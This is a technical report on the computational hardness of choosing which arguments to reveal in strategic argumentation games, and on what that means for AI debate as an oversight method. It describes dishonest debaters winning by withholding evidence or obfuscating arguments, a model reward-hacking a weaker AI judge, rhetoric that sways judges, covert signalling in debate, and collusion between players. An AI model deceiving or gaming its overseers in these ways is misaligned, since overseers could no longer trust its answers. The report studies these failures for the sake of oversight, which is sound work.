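# Computational hardness of strategic argument and what it means for debate-based AI oversight

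## AI debate, argument graphs and the meaning of computational hardness

AI debate is a proposed method for overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot check on their own. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that training systems to win such debates would also train them to tell the truth, since each debater gains by exposing the other's errors.

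A debater chooses what to say and what to leave out, so a debater with the true answer might lose because the other side chooses cleverly what to reveal. Computer scientists who study formal models of argument have analysed games of this kind and proved that finding a good move can take an infeasible amount of computation. It is unclear whether this should reassure an overseer, because the hardness protects the honest side if misleading the judge requires the infeasible computation, but protects the deceiver if answering the misleading argument requires it.

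### Why an overseer would want a debate

Developers commonly train AI systems by having people compare outputs and then pushing the system towards the ones they prefer. This works even for tasks that people cannot perform, provided they can recognise a good performance. For example, people can judge whether a simulated robot did a backflip even though they could not steer its joints through one by hand. Training becomes unreliable when people cannot recognise good work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the finished paper would find that very hard to detect.

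A judge who can't reliably evaluate answers is also a poor source of reward for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model judging whether each solution was right. The trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a second player to argue against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer.

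Debate is attractive because a system as strong as the one under examination searches for errors, and the judge has to decide only the point on which the two disagree.

### One debate, from question to verdict

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The debate is a zero-sum game in which the judge reads the exchange and names a winner.

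"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

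The debate therefore follows a single line through a very large tree of possible points and counterpoints, and never lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the climate in February. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go, where a novice can learn something about an opening move by watching two strong players finish the game and counting the score. A single line is good evidence only if both players chose their moves well. The method as a whole rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues treat as empirical.

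The holiday example is also a small instance of the problem this report examines. Bob wins with the expedited service only if he knows about it. If only Alice knew, she could mention the passport, keep quiet about the faster service, and win with the worse destination. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same trained network for both debaters, which should give them similar knowledge, but not every debate will be so evenly matched.

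AI researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge, and we discuss only the latter here.

### Argument graphs and the grounded rule

Argumentation theory grew out of work on logic and commonsense reasoning, while the theory of AI debate developed separately from complexity theory and the problem of supervising AI. As a result, argumentation theorists model networks of arguments that attack one another, and debate theorists model protocols in which powerful debaters try to convince a judge with limited computing power.

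The standard model of argumentation comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which. It can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Dung ignores the arguments' internal content and considers only their place in the graph.

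Take three arguments about a closed bridge.

- **A:** The bridge can reopen, because it carried its test load.
- **B:** The test proves little, because inspectors have since found a cracked girder.
- **C:** Engineers have replaced the girder that the inspectors complained of.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Which of them should a reasonable person accept? An acceptance rule answers that for any graph. The most cautious of the standard ones is the grounded rule, and it works in rounds. Say that a set of arguments *S* defends an argument if *S* contains an attacker for each of that argument's attackers, and write *F*(*S*) for all the arguments that *S* defends. Start from the empty set and apply *F* until nothing changes:

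- *F*(∅) = {C}. Nothing attacks C, so it needs no defence. A and B both have attackers that the empty set cannot answer.
- *F*({C}) = {A, C}. B is A's only attacker, and C attacks B.
- *F*({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing new has come in, so the procedure stops.

The grounded rule accepts C and A and rejects B. It is more cautious when arguments attack each other in a circle. Dung uses a well-known example about Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded rule accepts neither in the first round and ends up accepting nothing. Less cautious rules allow a reasoner to accept one argument or the other.

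Suppose that, in the bridge example, only the party who wants the bridge kept shut has the engineers' record, and withholds it. The judge's graph then lacks C and contains only A and B. Nothing attacks B, so B stands and A falls, which reverses the verdict of the full framework, the graph of every argument that either side holds. The true side can therefore lose even though nobody has said anything false, at least where one side knows things that the other does not. Choosing what to withhold is easy with three arguments, but with three hundred, revealing one argument may defeat an opposing claim and also expose one of the party's own to attack, so choosing what to reveal becomes a problem in its own right.

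### What "hard" means

In complexity theory, a problem is a family of questions of the same form, with inputs of every size. Its difficulty is how fast the work needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, usually in the worst case, so this measure doesn't apply to a single graph with three arguments.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Theorists treat such algorithms as feasible, and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that they can settle. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, use sorting to illustrate the difference between feasible and infeasible methods. Sorting a hundred names by repeatedly swapping neighbours takes about 10,000 steps at worst, which even a machine doing a hundred steps a second finishes in two minutes. Trying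 every possible order may take about 10¹⁵⁸ attempts, or more than 10¹³⁸ years at a trillion attempts a second, so faster hardware makes almost no difference. The grounded rule runs in polynomial time because each round is quick to compute and there are never many more rounds than arguments, so a judge who has the whole graph can apply it easily.

**NP** is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that someone can check in polynomial time. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at three large tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. The host can check a finished plan by going through the list of quarrels, but finding a plan may take far longer.

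**coNP** contains the questions for which every "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. One example is "Is it true that no seating plan works?" A single working plan proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a form of short proof that covers every guest list for which the answer is "yes".

A **reduction** is a quick translation of one problem into another that keeps the answers the same. For example, the seating problem can be translated into the problem of fitting a school's exams into three sittings so that no pupil has two exams at once. Each guest becomes an exam, and two exams have a pupil in common exactly when the two guests have quarrelled. Any fast method for timetabling would then seat the guests as well, so timetabling is at least as hard as seating.

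A problem is **complete** for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The three-table problem is NP-complete, and so is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A polynomial-time method for any one NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. NP-completeness alone does not imply that a problem needs exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the stronger assumption that 3-SAT, a restricted form of the formula problem, does need exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs against the hypothesis, which the blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed soon afterwards.

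Above NP come questions that **alternate** between "there is" and "for all". A relief agency may ask whether there is a delivery plan that works for all combinations of flooded roads. A proposed plan is no longer easy to check, since the number of combinations doubles with every road. A debate of two statements has the same shape. Write *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 when the judge sides with Alice on question *q* after she says *x* and Bob replies *y*. Alice has a winning statement exactly when

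∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when there is something she can say that survives every reply. Each further alternation goes up one level in what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy.

**PSPACE**, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, contains every level of that hierarchy. The natural example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end within a set number of moves. The question alternates at every turn, since the first player needs a move such that, for every reply, they have another move, and so on to the end. A program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, but the number of lines is enormous. Debate reaches PSPACE in Irving and colleagues' idealised analysis.

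These labels describe tasks, and the people in a debate have different tasks. Applying the grounded rule to a graph is in P, but choosing which private arguments to add to the graph can be NP-complete, as in the strategic argumentation game, where two players take turns revealing their arguments.

### Lying, withholding, missing the reply and misjudging

An honest debater, one who argues for the correct answer and follows the protocol, can lose in several ways that are easy to confuse. The bridge example helps to distinguish them.

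The opponent might lie and tell the judge that the engineers never replaced the girder. Debate addresses this danger more directly than any other, because the other side can attack a false statement.

A debater who withholds a fact makes no false statement about it and gives the other side nothing to attack. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) defines its subject as deciding what to disclose in a debate to achieve one's aim, and uses a murder dialogue to show why a party might withhold information. The accused says that his identity card, found near the scene, had been stolen. Later he claims that he was at a certain facility at the time, and the prosecutor answers that nobody can enter it without an identity card. The alibi answers one charge but undermines his explanation for the card. An honest debater can also be tempted to withhold a true fact, since it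 may well help the wrong side when the judge doesn't know the other relevant facts.

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the players could mislead the judge only by choosing which true evidence to show. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. Each claimed that it was a particular digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing genuine pixels from the image. The judge could identify 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and it reached the right verdict in 88.9% of six-pixel debates. In the other 11.1%, the dishonest player won using only genuine pixels. Many of those wins involved passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not show the blank spot that would have ruled out an 8.

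*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is right, a debater can stay accurate enough to win and still use its choice among acceptable statements to convey information about another matter. This failure differs from the one discussed here, where the withholding changes who wins.

The honest debater might also fail to find the right reply. For example, the opponent might hand over the engineers' record as one page among a million. The winning argument exists, but the debater cannot find it in time. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the existence of a winning strategy does not imply that anyone can find it. Debate theorists have studied a severe form of this problem called the obfuscated argument, which Li and colleagues describe as a dishonest argument that one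 debater can produce efficiently and the other cannot efficiently refute. More disclosure would immediately solve withholding, but it would not help here.

Finally, the judge may err by giving the crack too much weight, even after seeing the record and hearing the honest debater explain it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested for this kind of error with detective stories whose culprits they knew. They told both AI debaters to keep to the facts of the story, then rewrote one side's speeches with devices such as jargon or extra length. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure probably overstates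 the effect of ordinary rhetoric.

Judges also differ in how much they gain from a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while weaker AI judges made no comparable gain in most settings. Lechner and colleagues prove that a judge's occasional errors need not average out over many debates. In some learning problems where debaters with a perfect judge would make at most *d* mistakes, *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* times *k*.

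## Choosing which arguments to reveal is NP-complete

In the bridge example, the party that wanted the bridge shut only had to withhold one inconvenient record. Governatori and colleagues study a harder version of that choice, the strategic argumentation game, in which both sides hold many arguments and choose among them each turn. Deciding which arguments to reveal is NP-complete, even under the grounded rule.

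### The rules of the game

Two players, a proponent (Pr) and an opponent (Op), dispute one claim. Every argument in the full framework starts in a common pool that both players can see, in Pr's private store, or in Op's private store. Neither player knows what is in the other's store. They agree on what counts as an argument, which arguments attack which, and the acceptance rule that decides the dispute.

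On each turn, a player moves a set of arguments from their private store into the common pool. The move is legal only if the enlarged pool gives the verdict the player wants. If *C* is the common pool and *P* is Pr's private store, then Pr needs a set *T* ⊆ *P* such that the acceptance rule accepts the claim in *C* ∪ *T*. After the move, the pool is *C* ∪ *T* and Pr's store is *P* \ *T*. A player with no legal move loses. Players cannot take an argument back, but they may attack their own arguments. An adjudicator throws out arguments that a player has made up.

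Players may reveal several arguments at once because a single argument is sometimes not enough to save a claim that stands in the full framework. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, gives an example with eight arguments. Op's arguments B and D both attack Pr's claim A. Pr has answered B with C and D with E, and Op then reveals F, which attacks both C and E. Pr still holds G, which attacks B, and H, which attacks D, and Op has no argument that attacks either. Revealing G and H together saves A, but neither is enough alone, so Pr would lose the claim if players could reveal only one argument per turn.

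This freedom also makes the problem hard. A player with *n* private arguments has 2ⁿ sets to choose from, about a thousand for ten arguments and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. A player limited to one argument per turn would have only *n* moves to test, and each test is quick under the grounded rule.

In the symmetric version of the game, Op must establish the opposite of the claim, while in the asymmetric version Op need only prevent the claim from being established. Governatori and colleagues compare these goals to the traditional Scottish verdicts of "not guilty" and "not proven".

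The difference can change who wins. In the rule-based form of the game, players build arguments from defeasible rules. The rule *a* ⇒ *b* lets a player conclude *b* from *a* unless contrary evidence defeats the inference. Some rules take priority over others. When two rules lead to opposite conclusions and neither has priority, neither conclusion follows.

Suppose Pr claims *p* and opens with *a* ⇒ *p*, where *a* is a fact that both players know. Op has two possible replies:

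- *c* ⇒ ¬*p*, which has no priority over Pr's rule and can therefore only block it.
- *b* ⇒ ¬*p*, which does have priority, but which Op can use only by revealing the fact *b*.

Pr holds the fact *d* and the rule *b*, *d* ⇒ *p*, which has priority over Op's second reply but can't be used until someone reveals *b*. In the symmetric game, Op has to prove ¬*p*, so Op must play the second reply. That reply reveals *b*, which lets Pr use the rule and win. In the asymmetric game, Op can win by playing the first reply, which doesn't reveal *b*.

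The murder dialogue, in which an alibi undermines an earlier excuse, has the same structure. The accused first claims that his ID card was stolen, and this claim takes priority over the card as evidence against him. The prosecution has the rule *at_facility_A* ⇒ ¬*ID_stolen*, but cannot apply it until someone asserts that the accused was at the facility. The accused asserts this himself, because his alibi, *at_facility_A* ⇒ ¬*only_at_crime_scene*, needs the same premise.

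### Revealing too much

Governatori and colleagues also give a smaller example, in which Pr wants to prove *b*:

- Facts that both players know: *a*, *d*, *f*.
- Pr's private rules: *a* ⇒ *b*, *d* ⇒ *c*, *c* ⇒ *b*.
- Op's private rules: *c* ⇒ *e*, and *e*, *f* ⇒ ¬*b*.

Pr can argue for *b* in two ways. In the shorter one, Pr reveals only *a* ⇒ *b*. To counter with *e*, *f* ⇒ ¬*b*, Op needs *e*, which depends on *c*. Nobody has established *c*, so Pr wins.

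If Pr takes the long route and reveals *d* ⇒ *c* and *c* ⇒ *b*, this proves *b* at first, but it also proves *c*. Op can then derive *e* from *c*, and ¬*b* from *e* and *f*. The example has no priorities, so *b* and ¬*b* block each other, which is all Op needs in the asymmetric game (in the symmetric game, Op's last rule would need priority). Pr can still add *a* ⇒ *b*, but Op's rule blocks that too. Revealing all three rules at the start fails for the same reason.

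A second example suggests that Pr sometimes does better by revealing more than the minimum. The facts are the same, but Pr now has the rules *a* ⇒ *b* and *d* ⇒ ¬*c*. Op's first rule is *f* ⇒ *c*, and its second is *d*, *c* ⇒ ¬*b*. If Pr reveals only *a* ⇒ *b*, Op derives *c*, then ¬*b*, and blocks the claim. If Pr reveals both rules, *c* and ¬*c* block each other, so Op's second rule lacks its premise *c*, and *b* stands.

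But only the second mistake can be fixed. In the second example Pr can still play *d* ⇒ ¬*c* on the next turn and win, whereas in the first, nothing can remove *c* once it has been played. Maher proves a general result of this kind for games on argument graphs. A move is minimal if no smaller part of it would have achieved the player's aim. Every non-minimal move does no better than some minimal move, because the player can always add the spare arguments later.

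So a player who cares only about winning has no reason to reveal an argument before it becomes necessary, and withholding is ordinary good play in this game. However, the result does not determine which minimal move Pr should make. Both of Pr's routes in the first example are minimal, since neither works with a rule missing, but only one wins, and Pr cannot tell which without knowing what Op holds.

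### A claim that stands and still loses

The next example uses an argument graph and the grounded rule. Pr holds A and C, and Op holds B1, B2 and D. The bridge will serve again as an illustration:

- **A** (Pr): The bridge can reopen, because it carried its test load.
- **B1** (Op): Inspectors have since found a cracked girder. This attacks A.
- **C** (Pr): The engineers' record shows that they replaced the girder. This attacks B1.
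- **D** (Op): That record concerns a different bridge. This attacks C.
- **B2** (Op): The records office has checked and confirmed that it concerns this one. This attacks D.

In the full framework, nothing attacks B2, so the grounded rule accepts it in the first round. B2 defeats D, so the rule accepts C in the second round. C defeats B1, so the rule accepts A in the third, and the bridge can reopen.

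Now let the players play. Pr reveals A. Op reveals B1, which defeats it. Pr reveals C, which defeats B1 and restores A. Op reveals D, which defeats C, so B1 stands again and A falls. Pr has nothing left and loses. The argument that would have rescued Pr is B2, and it is in Op's store. (The papers that present this graph name B1 as D's attacker at one point, evidently by mistake, since Maher also remarks that B2 attacks one of Op's own arguments.)

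Pr would lose even with unlimited computing power, because Pr cannot reveal the missing argument. Op's replies are also easy to find, so computational hardness plays no part in this defeat. Changing the order does not help Pr either. If Pr opens with A and C together, Op answers with B1 and D together.

Some researchers would call Op dishonest, or even a liar, for putting forward D while holding an argument that defeats it. Governatori and colleagues find this harsh, because a player with incomplete knowledge does not know which arguments stand in the full framework. Their defence has some force even here, since Pr may hold a good answer to B2 that Op does not know about. But it does not help a judge who wanted to know whether the bridge was safe. Governatori and colleagues call their game sound because the winner's position follows from the common pool of arguments, but that pool contains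 only what the players chose to put there.

### From a logical formula to a choice of arguments

*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, by Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, gave the first proof that choosing a move is hard. It was circulated in 2013 and published in 2014. The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem about an agent whose intentions conflict with an obligation. The problem is to decide whether the agent can drop some of its intentions so that it meets this obligation again and keeps all its other obligations. In the proof, choosing which intentions to keep becomes choosing which rules to reveal. Maher soon found a simpler proof that starts from 3-SAT, and the later chapter by Governatori and colleagues outlines it.

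An instance of 3-SAT is a formula made of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives. An alternative is either a variable or its negation, and logicians call both of these literals. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause. The reduction turns a formula with clauses *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ into a position in the game:

1. For every variable *x*, Pr privately holds the two rules ⇒ *x* and ⇒ ¬*x*. They have no premises, so Pr can assert either one at will.
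2. For every clause *C*ⱼ and every literal *l* in it, the common pool contains the rule *l* ⇒ *c*ⱼ. One true literal is enough to establish the clause.
3. The common pool also contains the rule *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ ⇒ *sat*.

Pr's claim is *sat*, and no rule has priority over any other. Take the formula

(*x* ∨ *y* ∨ ¬*z*) ∧ (¬*x* ∨ *y* ∨ *z*).

Pr holds six private rules, two for each variable. The common pool contains *x* ⇒ *c*₁, *y* ⇒ *c*₁ and ¬*z* ⇒ *c*₁ for the first clause; ¬*x* ⇒ *c*₂, *y* ⇒ *c*₂ and *z* ⇒ *c*₂ for the second; and *c*₁, *c*₂ ⇒ *sat*. The results of three of Pr's possible choices are as follows.

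| Rules that Pr reveals | First clause | Second clause | Is *sat* proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⇒ *x*, ⇒ ¬*y*, ⇒ *z* | holds, through *x* | holds, through *z* | yes |
| ⇒ *x*, ⇒ ¬*y*, ⇒ ¬*z* | holds, through *x* and ¬*z* | fails | no |
| all six | fails | fails | no |

The second choice fails because each of the second clause's literals (¬*x*, *y* and *z*) is the opposite of something Pr has asserted. The third fails because Pr asserts both *x* and ¬*x*, which block each other, and the same happens with *y* and *z*. With every literal blocked, neither clause holds and Pr proves nothing. The construction depends on this blocking, because without it Pr could reveal everything and would have nothing to choose.

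It remains to show that Pr has a legal move exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Given a satisfying assignment, Pr reveals the rules for exactly the literals that it makes true. No two of these clash and every clause contains at least one of them, so *sat* follows. Conversely, a move that proves *sat* must prove every *c*ⱼ, so each clause contains a literal that Pr revealed without its opposite. Making all such literals true satisfies the formula, whatever the values of the remaining variables. Governatori and colleagues argue slightly differently, claiming that a winning set of literals must be consistent. That is not quite right, since in the example Pr can reveal both ⇒ *x* and ⇒ ¬*x* along with ⇒ *y* and still prove *sat*, because no clause depends on *x*.

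A program can write out the position in time proportional to the length of the formula. A fast general method for finding legal moves would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Membership in NP is the easier half of the proof. The evidence for a "yes" answer is the set of rules to reveal, which cannot be larger than the player's store. A verifier adds these rules to the common pool, computes what follows, and checks whether the claim is among the conclusions. In this logic, computing the conclusions takes time linear in the number and length of the rules.

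Op's problem is just as hard. In the symmetric game, the same proof works with the players exchanged. In the asymmetric game, Op doesn't have to prove anything, so Governatori and colleagues change the position. They add the rule ⇒ ¬*sat* to the common pool, which makes ¬*sat* the claim Op must stop. Op can do so only by bringing the rule for *sat* into play, which requires a set of literals that satisfies the formula.

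### Extending the result to the grounded rule

The logic in this proof uses ambiguity blocking, which handles conflicts between arguments differently from the grounded rule. Suppose there are four rules without priorities: ⇒ *a*, ⇒ ¬*a*, ⇒ *b* and *a* ⇒ ¬*b*. The first two block each other, so *a* does not follow. Under ambiguity blocking, *b* follows because the only argument against it relies on *a*, which has not been established. Under ambiguity propagation, which corresponds to the grounded rule, *b* does not follow, because *a* has not been refuted either and the argument against *b* still has some force.

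The 3-SAT construction still works for Pr after the change, since none of its rules supports the negation of a clause or of *sat*. It fails for Op. If Op reveals every literal, *x* and ¬*x* both remain strong enough to support the clauses, and the clauses support *sat*, which is enough to block ¬*sat* whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Governatori and colleagues instead use earlier results showing that each kind of logic can simulate the other after a polynomial-time translation. They conclude that the move problem is NP-complete for both players in both the symmetric and asymmetric games, and they extend the result to ASPIC+, a widely used system for building arguments out of rules, under the grounded rule.

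The problem is still NP-complete when the players share all their rules and only facts are private. Any private rule can be replaced by a shared rule with one extra premise, plus a private fact that supplies the premise and belongs to the rule's original owner. Revealing that fact has the same effect as revealing the original rule. Two parties who agree completely on how to reason from evidence can therefore still face an NP-complete choice about which evidence to mention.

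Argument graphs need a separate proof, because the number of arguments can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the rule set. *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2016) gives one. Dung's graphs have no negation, so the proof needs attacks that penalise a player for asserting both *p* and ¬*p*. It builds these from a small set of arguments for each variable. The player privately holds two arguments, I(*p*) and I(¬*p*). The common pool contains A(*p*) and A(¬*p*), which represent the two truth values, and N ("neither") and B ("both"), each of which attacks the disputed claim. I(*p*) attacks A(¬*p*) and N, I(¬*p*) attacks A(*p*) and N, and A(*p*) and A(¬*p*) both attack B.

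- If the player reveals neither private argument, nothing attacks N, and N defeats the claim.
- If the player reveals both, they defeat A(*p*) and A(¬*p*). Nothing is left to hold back B, and B defeats the claim.
- If the player reveals only I(*p*), it defeats N and A(¬*p*). A(*p*) stands and defeats B, so the claim survives and *p* counts as true.

The rest of the graph tests whether the chosen truth values satisfy the formula. Maher shows that finding a move under the grounded rule is NP-complete for both Pr and Op, whether Op wants the claim defeated or only unaccepted. He extends the hardness result to more than a dozen existing languages for defeasible reasoning, so it isn't specific to one formalism.

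### Other acceptance rules and other aims

The grounded rule always yields a single set of accepted arguments. Other rules can yield several, each a coherent way of settling the dispute. The stable rule, for instance, allows any set whose members do not attack one another but together attack every argument outside the set. In the Nixon example, it allows two sets, one in which he is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

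When there are several sets, Pr may need the claim to belong to at least one of them, to all of them, or to more than half. Governatori and colleagues compare such aims to legal standards of proof, likening membership of at least one set to a scintilla of evidence and membership of more than half to the balance of probabilities.

The Aim Verification problem is to check whether a given pool of arguments satisfies a player's aim. The Desired Outcome problem, which players face on every turn, is to find private arguments that would make the pool satisfy that aim. Maher gives the difficulty of both problems for the grounded and stable rules, with Op always trying to prevent whatever Pr wants. Every entry below except "polynomial time" is a class for which the problem is complete.

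| Rule and Pr's aim | Checking Pr's aim | Finding a move for Pr | Finding a move for Op |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded: the claim is accepted | polynomial time | NP | NP |
| Stable: at least one set contains the claim | NP | NP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Stable: every set contains the claim | coNP | Σ₂ᵖ | NP |
| Stable: more than half the sets contain the claim | PP | NP with a PP oracle | NP with a PP oracle |

Σ₂ᵖ is the class of questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all …?", one level above NP. PP covers majority questions, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. "NP with a PP oracle" covers questions about whether some choice makes such a majority true.

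The pattern in the table arises because finding a move puts "there is a set of arguments such that" in front of the checking question. If the checking question already starts with "there is", the two phrases merge and the complexity stays the same. So when Pr needs only one stable set that contains the claim, checking and finding are both NP-complete. If the checking question starts with "for all", the new phrase adds a quantifier alternation and moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

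This also explains why the two players' tasks can differ under the stable rule. If Pr needs only one favourable set, Op must find a move that leaves none. If Pr needs every set to be favourable, Op has to produce just one exception. The harder search therefore falls to whichever player needs a condition to hold for every set, and that player may or may not be the one with the truth.

Some graphs have no stable set, for example three arguments that attack one another in a cycle. A player who is about to lose might try to create such a graph so that the rule returns no verdict. Deciding whether the player has a move that does this is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

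Governatori and colleagues cover five more acceptance rules, and the next table gives the results for Pr. In the table, a set is complete if its members do not attack one another and it contains exactly the arguments it defends. An argument is undecided if the set neither contains nor attacks it.

| Rule | Sets that it allows | Pr needs one set: check, then find a move | Pr needs every set: check, then find a move |
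|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | all complete sets | NP, then NP | polynomial time, then NP |
| Preferred | complete sets that no other complete set extends | NP, then NP | Π₂ᵖ, then Σ₃ᵖ |
| Semi-stable | complete sets with as few undecided arguments as possible | Σ₂ᵖ, then Σ₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ, then Σ₃ᵖ |
| Ideal | the largest complete set inside every preferred set | within Θ₂ᵖ, then Σ₂ᵖ | the same |
| Eager | the largest complete set inside every semi-stable set | Π₂ᵖ, then Σ₃ᵖ | the same |

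Π₂ᵖ questions have the form "for all x, there is a y", and Σ₃ᵖ questions have the form "there is an x such that for all y, there is a z". Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with a small number of calls to an NP solver. Although the ideal rule is defined in terms of every preferred set, Dunne's *The Computational Complexity of Ideal Semantics I* shows that finding the ideal set is easier than deciding whether every preferred set contains a given argument.

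Choosing a move is NP-complete or harder under all of these rules, but the rule affects how much help a weak judge needs. The judge can check any pool of arguments unaided under the grounded rule, but under the stable rule checking is itself NP-complete or worse, so the judge would need help from the debaters. If Pr has to show that at least one stable set contains the claim, Pr can present that set and the judge can verify it quickly. If Pr has to show that every stable set contains the claim, Pr has no comparably short proof, though Op can refute Pr by presenting one stable set that omits it.

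### One legal move is not a win

The theorem shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a player has a legal move now, given the current pool of arguments and that player's private store. It does not cover whether the move leads to victory.

The 3-SAT position illustrates the gap, because Pr can solve an NP-complete problem correctly and still lose on the next turn in the asymmetric game. Pr reveals ⇒ *x*, ⇒ ¬*y* and ⇒ *z*, which proves *sat*. In the reduction, Op holds the same private rules as Pr. This does not matter in the symmetric game, because Op has no rule that leads to ¬*sat*, and Pr wins at once. In the asymmetric game, Op replies with ⇒ ¬*x*, which blocks *x*, so the first clause and *sat* both fail. To restore the first clause, Pr would need *y* or ¬*z*, but Pr has already asserted their opposites.

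Pr could not have foreseen the reply by calculation alone, because Op's rules were private. A model of the opponent may help a player choose between legal moves, but it does not reduce the worst-case difficulty of finding one. Each player must reveal something new on every turn, so there are at most about as many rounds as there are arguments in the smaller store. Playing a whole game legally therefore requires solving only a polynomial number of NP problems. Finding a strategy that is certain to beat an opponent whose arguments are known is much harder.

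Suppose that the judge in an AI debate applies the grounded rule to whatever the debaters have said, that a debater may reveal any number of arguments in one turn, and that each turn must reverse the current verdict. Under these assumptions, the honest and dishonest debaters face the same kind of search on their turns, so the theorem gives neither an advantage. The formal game ends when a player has no legal move, but a debater with limited computing power might have one, fail to find it, and concede. Either debater could lose this way, but NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often this would happen.

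The second assumption matters most. If each turn allows at most three arguments, a debater with a hundred arguments has about 167,000 possible moves, and a computer can test them all. For any fixed limit, the number of moves is polynomial in the size of the debater's store, so choosing one under the grounded rule takes polynomial time. A designer could therefore remove the hardness by keeping turns short, but a tight enough limit brings back the problem in Maher's eight-argument example, where Pr needed G and H together.

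## Playing against known arguments, and collusion between players

The strategic argumentation game assumes that neither player knows the other's private arguments. Maher examines what happens when players violate this assumption through espionage or collusion. In espionage, one player secretly learns the other's arguments. In collusion, the players agree beforehand who will win and then play a game that looks genuine. Maher has in mind lawyers or software agents who argue for clients and may not be loyal to them.

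### Turning knowledge into a sure win

Stolen knowledge is useful at once in the example where Pr could prove *b* by a short route or a long one, because Pr only has to learn Op's two rules to see that the long route loses. In the bridge example the same kind of knowledge is worthless, because Pr still cannot reveal the records office's confirmation after learning that Op holds it.

A strategy specifies what a player reveals for every common pool that might arise. The Winning Strategy problem is to decide, given both stores, whether Pr has a strategy that wins whatever Op does. Maher proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete under the grounded and stable rules. It is also PSPACE-complete under all the other acceptance rules and aims that Governatori and colleagues cover.

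Polynomial memory is enough because the games are short and a program can examine one line of play at a time.

Maher shows that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE by translating logical formulas with alternating quantifiers into games. Pr chooses the values of the "there is" variables and Op chooses those of the "for all" variables. As in the proof for single moves, each variable has a pair of private arguments, and revealing one sets the variable to true or false. Pr wins if the final assignment satisfies the formula, so Pr has a winning strategy exactly when the quantified formula is true.

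The hard part of the proof is the order of play. Consider

∃*x* ∀*y* ((*x* ∨ ¬*y*) ∧ (¬*x* ∨ *y*)).

The part in brackets is true when *x* and *y* have the same value. The whole formula is false, because no single value of *x* matches both values of *y*. If Pr could wait for Op to set *y* and then copy it, Pr would win anyway, and the game would represent ∀*y* ∃*x*, which is true. The rules let players reveal any argument on any turn, so the graph has to put players at a disadvantage if they set variables out of order. Maher calls this the main technical difficulty.

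The graphs in this proof contain no cycles of attacks. On such graphs, the grounded, stable and other rules all accept the same arguments, so one construction covers them all.

### Hardness as a deterrent

Maher treats this difficulty as a safeguard. He calls a game resistant to a form of cheating if exploiting the cheating is computationally harder than playing honestly.

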